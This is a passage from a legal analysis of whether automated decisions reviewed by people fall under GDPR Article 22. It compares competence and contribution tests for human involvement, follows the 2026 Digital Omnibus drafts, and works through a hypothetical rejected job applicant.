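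EDRi's other objection, that the new necessity test would greatly expand controllers' discretion, is stronger. The Working Party had held that the contract exception does not apply if other effective and less intrusive means exist. The Commission's recital limited this comparison to automated solutions. A controller would have to choose the less intrusive of two equally effective programs, but would not have to consider whether an employee could do the job. Under that test, the Austrian energy supplier would not have needed the calculation that manual checks would take about 18 full-time employees.

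The proposal would not have changed the meaning of "solely", but it would have made the word less important. A bank that can easily rely on the contract exception has less reason to add an employee to the process and call the result a human decision. It could admit that the software decides and offer human intervention afterwards. Some applicants would benefit because their right to a review would no longer be in doubt, but others would lose an employee who actually reads the files before the bank refuses anyone. EDRi warned that human intervention could then become a formality.

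The Council of the EU's first draft, dated 20 February 2026, appeared to remove the changes to Article 22, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal. The Council's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), returned to the article and restored the right "not to be subject to" solely automated decisions. But the recital still stated that a controller may automate a decision that a person could also take. The May draft therefore addressed EDRi's complaint about the form of the rule while keeping at least part of what EDRi had criticised about necessity.

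The presidency's June note on its next draft, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists the ways the compromise would simplify the GDPR. The list includes changes to breach notifications and impact assessments, but not to Article 22. The presidency also wrote that simplification should not substantively revise the GDPR's core principles and concepts.

On 21 October 2026, the member states' ambassadors agreed a 179-page negotiating mandate, document ST 14756/26 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers the mandate's provisions on personal data, AI training and cookies and mentions no change to Article 22. A summary can omit a small amendment,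 so this is only weak evidence that the governments have left the article unchanged.

The European Parliament has no position yet. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rijo reports that members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. It cannot begin negotiating with the Council until it has done so, and the present Article 22 therefore still applies.

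Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's drafts of February and May define human involvement. The May draft would add definitions of terms such as "web browser" and "scientific research" to the GDPR, but it does not define what a reviewer must do. White does not mention such a definition in the October mandate either. Unless Parliament adds one and the Council accepts it, the Omnibus will leave the courts to choose between the competence test and the contribution test.

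### What people still lack outside Article 22

| Law | Operative words | Test it resembles | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Disputed | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, a way to contest |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | "not materially influencing the outcome" | Weight of the machine's output, with a low threshold | Nothing directly |
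| AI Act, Article 86 | "on the basis of the output" | Neither; some reliance on the system is enough | An explanation |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(2) | "competence, training and authority" | Competence test, for overseers | Nothing directly |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | "taken by a human being" | Undefined | A human decision on suspension or dismissal |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | "taken or supported" | Neither; support from software is enough | An explanation and a review, with written reasons for serious decisions |
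| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | "involves the use of automated processing" | Neither; any use in the assessment is enough | An explanation, a chance to express a view, a review |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "no meaningful human involvement" | Contribution test, possibly cumulative | Information, human intervention, a way to contest |

These laws do not favour the competence test over the contribution test, though a controller might cite them to defend a lenient reading of Article 22. They show that legislators know how to cover decisions that software merely supports, so "solely" must mean something narrower. But both tests accept that some human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. If an official assesses a case with the help of software, the decision is not solely automated under the contribution test either.

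Outside Article 22, the level of protection depends on the kind of decision. Borrowers and platform workers can now obtain an explanation and a review, at least where national law is in place. They still cannot use Article 22 to challenge how heavily a lender or platform relied on software, because lenders and platforms need an exception under Article 22(2) only when a decision is solely automated.

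Customers refused an electricity or phone contract have less protection. If an employee at the supplier had confirmed the refusal and a court accepted this as human involvement, neither directive would help the customer. From December 2027 the customer may be entitled to an explanation under Article 86, provided that the score came from an AI system and the supplier counts as its deployer, but would have no right under these laws to have the refusal reconsidered.

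Job applicants are in much the same position, though a rejection can matter far more to them. Suppose software marks a candidate red and a trained hiring manager glances at her file before rejecting her. If that glance takes the decision outside Article 22, she has no right to human intervention under the GDPR, and the directives give her no substitute unless she applied to a digital work platform. Article 86 may eventually let her find out what part the software played. She could use that information in a discrimination claim or to argue that the rejection was solely automated, but the employer would not have to read her application again.

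## Which test protects data subjects better

Suppose software marks a job applicant red, and a hiring manager with full power to invite her to an interview rejects her after a glance at her file. The rejection falls under Article 22 on the contribution test but not on the competence test, so the contribution test seems to protect her better. But the extra rights help her little if she can't prove what the manager did, or if employers respond by taking managers out of the process altogether.

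### How many decisions fall under Article 22

The contribution test covers more of the decisions that people with real powers sign off than the competence test does. A controller can reply that people outside Article 22 still have plenty of protection. Mike describes a January 2021 case in which the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) found that Caixabank's profiling did not fall under Article 22(1), because employees used their own judgment in credit and pricing decisions. The AEPD still fined the bank 6 million euros for informing customers badly about the profiles and relying on invalid consent.

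Controllers can't avoid a data protection impact assessment by adding a human reviewer. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, point out that the rule requiring an assessment for extensive profiling does not contain the word "solely". Bygrave argues that more general norms, inside and outside the GDPR, may offer a stronger framework than the special provisions on automated decisions, which he finds too narrow and ambiguous on their own.

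However, none of these duties requires a person to examine Elena's application. If her rejection falls under Article 22, she gains its special protections in addition to the general ones. According to the CJEU's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), even a national law that permits solely automated decisions must provide for measures against errors and discrimination.

The exceptions weaken this advantage. An employer covered by one may let software reject Elena and review the decision only if she asks. Binns, whom Lazcoz and de Hert cite, objects to safeguards that depend on a request. Some people have fewer resources to contest a decision than others, and nobody contests a mistake in their own favour. Carefully assessing every application beforehand would be fairer, but a manager who does this and can act on the assessment passes both tests. Where reviewers have full powers, the tests give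 different results only if nobody assessed the case, and then Elena has no earlier review to lose.

The AI Act gives another reason to prefer the wider scope. According to Mike, Sarra noticed that the Act requires organisations to have competent people oversee high-risk systems, while human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. Under the competence test, an employer that puts such people in charge of the files could avoid its duties under Article 22 by complying with the AI Act. Elena would then lose her right to a human review and get only an explanation under Article 86, which *Déjà vu?*, a comparison of the two laws, describes as complementary protection.

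### Who can prove what the reviewer did

An employer can prove a manager's authority with a job description, but her contribution to a particular rejection leaves less evidence, and the employer holds all of it. Supporters of the competence test can fairly object that a right is of little use to a data subject if it depends on facts she cannot discover. Levitina warns that breaches may be impossible to detect in practice if nobody tells data subjects that software was involved.

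The accountability duty in Article 5(2) reduces this imbalance because it requires controllers to be able to show that they have followed the GDPR's principles, including lawfulness. An employer that says it needs no exception because a manager was involved is claiming that its processing is lawful, so it must be able to support that claim. Article 24 extends the duty to compliance with the GDPR as a whole. Sarra also puts the burden of proof on the controller, and the Amsterdam court in effect placed it on Uber.

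But Article 5(2) does not specify what counts as proof, so a court that favoured the competence test could accept the job description. The article also does not oblige the employer to show Elena its evidence. An authority or court usually asks the employer for proof only after someone complains.

The right of access in Article 15 helps Elena somewhat. In *Pankki S* (June 2023), the CJEU held that a Finnish bank's customer could learn when and for what purpose staff had consulted his data, though normally not which employees had done so. Elena could therefore find out that someone opened her file on a particular day. If the manager wrote down her view of the application, Elena could probably obtain that too, since in *Nowak* (2017) the CJEU treated an examiner's comments on exam answers as the candidate's personal data. If there is no note, that is some evidence in Elena's favour. Her claim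 to information about the software's logic is less secure. Mike cites a survey by Metikoš and Ausloos, who found that national courts disagree on whether this right exists outside Article 22.

Even complete records about Elena might not reveal much on their own. Levitina notes that a data subject is unlikely to see comparable decisions about other people. Lazcoz and de Hert argue that nobody can tell from a single decision whether automation bias affected the reviewer. They would examine reviewers' behaviour across the whole system through an impact assessment that the controller keeps up to date. If the manager rejected 2,000 red candidates in four hours, or about seven seconds each, that would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. Seven seconds on Elena's file alone would be weaker evidence, because the manager might have read it the day before.

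Article 22 protects Elena against a decision about her, and managers do not treat all files alike, so Lazcoz and de Hert go too far when they conclude that there is little room to judge case by case whether human involvement is meaningful. The pattern across decisions works better as a starting point. If it suggests rubber-stamping, the employer can still show that Elena's case was different, for instance with a note that mentions something specific in her application.

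### What each test encourages controllers to do

An employer can easily write "may overrule the system" into a job description. A strict competence test also requires the employer to pay for the manager's training and time, but the employer gains no legal advantage if the manager uses them. Levitina calls this danger "compliance washing", where controllers focus on the rules and neglect the people the rules protect.

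Cost also discourages careful review. Sartor and Lagioia, whom Lazcoz and de Hert quote, expect people not to review automated decisions seriously when the cost of a review exceeds the decision's importance to them or their organisation. The shops lose very little if they reject one good candidate out of thousands, because Elena bears most of the loss, but they have to pay for the twenty minutes a manager spends on a review. The contribution test gives the shops a reason to pay for that time, because a glance is not enough to take the decision outside Article 22 and a real assessment is.

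The contribution test could also encourage bad habits. An employer that fears being accused of rubber-stamping might tell managers to reverse one rejection in twenty. Random reversals would not satisfy the test if it were properly applied, but they might satisfy a looser version, such as Sarra's demand for an intervention that would have altered the outcome. The experiments on reviewers described earlier did not test such quotas, so we don't know how large this risk is.

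A more serious worry is that employers will remove the reviewer. If a cursory review no longer keeps them outside Article 22, they may see no reason to pay for it, and applicants would lose a manager who occasionally noticed a mistake. The exceptions to Article 22 are narrow, which limits this danger. Lazcoz and de Hert argue that a controller whose impact assessment shows that human review is meaningless should try other ways of dividing the work between people and software. If none of them helps, they say, the decisions are solely automated, and the controller must stop making them unless an exception applies.

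Employers that have an exception take on new duties when they remove people from decisions. In June 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho 2.6 million euros for breaches that included relying on the contract exception without taking the measures that Article 22(3) requires.

If an employer requires managers to record reasons only when they disagree with the software, agreeing saves them work. Levitina wants overseers who intervene to be able to explain their reasons. It would be better to ask for a short reason whether managers agree or disagree, at least for a sample of files.

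### When a contribution makes decisions better

Social workers in one of the studies described earlier improved on the software's results, while professionals in another let their own preferences about nationality influence them. A supporter of the competence test can point out that it at least requires training, whereas a manager who reads Elena's application and rejects her out of prejudice still satisfies the contribution test.

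That is true, but the prejudiced manager did make the decision, so it was not "solely automated". Elena should be able to challenge it under discrimination law or the GDPR's fairness principle. Lazcoz and de Hert blur the distinction between a bad human decision and an automated one when they write that human intervention is meaningful if the controller can demonstrate that reviewers contribute to lawful, fair and accurate processing. This is a sensible duty to place on employers, but it has an odd result as a test of what falls under Article 22, since a manager who studied every application and chose worse candidates than the software would be treated as if she had not been involved.

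A reviewer is most likely to correct errors when she knows something relevant that the software ignored. Binns reads Article 22(1) as dividing the work in this way, with software finding patterns across many cases and people considering the circumstances of each. Suppose the software lowered Elena's score because of a two-year gap in her CV, and her cover letter explains that she was nursing her father. The manager can see why the explanation matters without knowing how the software calculated the score.

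Brkan, whom Lazcoz and de Hert also quote, doubts that people can justify departing from a result based on complex relations within large amounts of data. This doubt is weak in the case of the cover letter, but stronger when the score combines hundreds of weak correlations and nothing in the file stands out. The manager may then have only a feeling about the candidate as a reason to reverse the result, and that feeling will vary from one manager to another.

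Clear criteria can reduce both blind agreement and arbitrary disagreement. In May 2021, Portugal's data protection authority assessed a university's plan to monitor exams with software that analysed students' behaviour through their webcams and estimated how likely they were to be cheating. The university argued that Article 22 did not apply because professors would decide whether to investigate. The authority disagreed, according to Mike, because the professors had no guidance on how to interpret the scores and might routinely approve the system's decisions. Without guidance, one professor could also investigate a student whom another would not. Competence therefore matters for the quality of a decision, but it does not prove that anyone contributed to it.

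### Human judgment or someone to answer for the result

Even if the software was right about her, Elena may feel that a person should have thought about her before turning her down. The European Commission feared that people would lose influence over decisions, and Lazcoz and de Hert connect that influence with dignity. On their view, Elena can influence the result only if a person can respond to her.

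This supports the contribution test less than one might expect. If a manager reads Elena's file without telling her, a human judges her case, but she cannot influence the decision because she does not know she could add anything to the review. Lazcoz and de Hert note that the GDPR gives her no right to learn about it. An interview before the decision would give her both human judgment and a chance to influence the outcome, but neither test requires one.

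A supporter of the competence test might say that we rarely expect the person responsible for a decision to have considered our case personally. A minister answers for decisions that officials make, and a hospital director answers for treatments she never saw. On this view, it is enough that someone with the power to correct a mistake has to answer for it.

But in these examples an official or a doctor did consider the case. If only software considered Elena's case, the manager can explain why she trusts the software but not why Elena was unsuitable. The employer is already responsible under the GDPR, so a manager who merely signs adds little accountability and may give the employer someone to blame.

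How much human judgment people are owed probably depends on the decision. Few drivers would feel slighted to learn that only a camera had measured their speed. Whether a job applicant would be a good colleague is a judgment about her as a person, so the case for human assessment is much stronger. But not just any human assessment will do, since being judged by a prejudiced manager is no more respectful to her than being judged by software.

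### The cumulative test and the scholars' proposals

The cumulative test requires both competence and contribution, because competence improves decisions and the power to change a decision protects data subjects only if someone uses it. Several scholars have reached similar positions, though they differ on what to check and when.

Mike draws three questions from the Portuguese decision: whether reviewers have guidelines for interpreting the output, whether they have criteria of their own, and whether they have a genuine opportunity to depart from the output. He also reports the standard that Metikoš and Ausloos found in the case law, which requires that a reviewer be able to understand the output, hear the data subject and reach a different conclusion. Elena's manager could meet all these conditions without reading the application. The conditions are useful for rejecting bad arrangements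 before launch, but they cannot establish what happened in Elena's case.

Mike seems aware of this when he discusses the dating app Grindr. In 2022 the AEPD found no breach of Article 22, because employees analysed automated signals before removing content or blocking accounts. Mike thinks authorities should examine whether such review is genuine when a platform moderates millions of items a day. That requires evidence about what employees do, so his criteria work best as the first half of a cumulative test.

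Lazcoz and de Hert take their criteria from the Article 29 Working Party. They observe that a controller can describe a reviewer's authority and competence in a fairly static way, while the requirements about her conduct need continuous assessment. This is a good reason to assess authority and competence before launch and conduct afterwards. They would also treat human intervention less as a matter of individual rights and more as part of the controller's accountability.

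This shift disadvantages Elena. Impact assessments are mainly self-assessments, as Lazcoz and de Hert acknowledge, and controllers must seek data subjects' views only "where appropriate". Levitina adds that such consultations may become formalities. A good assessment could protect thousands of applicants who never complain, but Elena cannot demand to see it, so it should supplement her individual rights, not replace them.

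Levitina's proposals include standards for reviewers' knowledge and moral character, and regular checks on their work. An employer would struggle to assess moral character fairly. It would be more practical to adopt her suggestion that controllers tell data subjects in every case about automated processing and the extent of human involvement. When rejecting an applicant, an employer could explain in two sentences that software had ranked the application and what the manager then did. Elena could then find out whether her rejection was solely automated without first having to prove that it was.

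### Different tests before and after the decision

The two tests could also be combined. The contribution test would determine whether Article 22 applies, and the competence test would govern the review that a data subject can demand afterwards.

This view has some merit. The words "based on" favour the contribution test for deciding whether Article 22 applies. When Elena later asks for human intervention, she can supply the facts and arguments herself, but she needs someone with the power to reverse the rejection, which a sympathetic employee may lack. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes the assumption that a person can step in when automated decision-making fails, and warns that oversight may become an "empty shell" if people do not fully understand or control the systems they monitor.

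Yet competence alone is not enough for the review either. If a second manager has every power but confirms the rejection without reading Elena's letter, her right to contest it has achieved nothing. Lazcoz and de Hert regard human intervention on request as a means of contesting the decision. The only difference they find between the Working Party's standards for involvement before the decision and review after it is that the later reviewer should also consider what the data subject has added. The later review therefore demands more of the reviewer.

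Contribution differs more between the two stages. Before the decision, the employer may choose whether to involve a person, and the contribution test only determines which rules apply. After the decision, the employer owes Elena an assessment, and she can more easily check whether she received one. If her letter explained the gap in her CV and the reply does not mention it, the omission is evidence that nobody considered her point. It would make sense for a different manager to carry out the review, although Article 22(3) does not expressly require this.

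### What Elena can demand under each test

Elena's rights depend on the test and, if Article 22 applies, on whether her prospective employer can rely on an exception. The contribution test and the cumulative test give the same result here because the manager had the power to invite her but assessed nothing.

| | Competence test | Contribution or cumulative test, with an exception | Contribution or cumulative test, without an exception |
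|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the rejection | Outside Article 22 | Solely automated but permitted, if safeguards are in place | Solely automated and unlawful |
| Information on request | Her data and general information about their use | Also the logic involved and an explanation of the result | Also the logic involved and an explanation of the result |
| Review by a person | No right under Article 22 | Human intervention, a chance to express her view, a way to contest | Not expressly provided; she can complain or go to court |

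Under the competence test, Elena can have the wrong dates for her last job corrected, but the shops do not have to reconsider her application. Beyond that, she has only a possible discrimination claim and, later, the explanation under the AI Act.

Suppose instead that a court applies the contribution test and that the shops received 30,000 applications for a few posts. The contract exception might then cover the automated rejection. Elena can demand an explanation, write about the two years with her father and have a manager consider her letter. The manager may still reject her for a good reason. If the shops have already filled the posts, a successful challenge may come too late to get her the job.

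With only 200 applications, the shops could hardly argue that automation was necessary. Consent would not help them much either, since an applicant who has to agree to be considered has little real choice. The rejection is then unlawful, but the right to human intervention in Article 22(3), as worded, covers only decisions that contract or consent permits, so it does not extend to this one. Elena can complain to the data protection authority, which can order the shops to comply with the GDPR, or she can go to court and claim compensation for any damage. The shops might comply by having a manager assess her application properly, but nobody can make them hire her.

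The result changes if a recruiter only rated Elena by phone and software then rejected her automatically, as with the bank clerk described earlier. Under the contribution test alone, she would have only the rights in the first column, while the competence test and the cumulative test would bring the rejection under Article 22. Elena therefore never has weaker rights under the cumulative test than under either of the others, though she might be worse off in practice if the shops responded by dropping the phone call.
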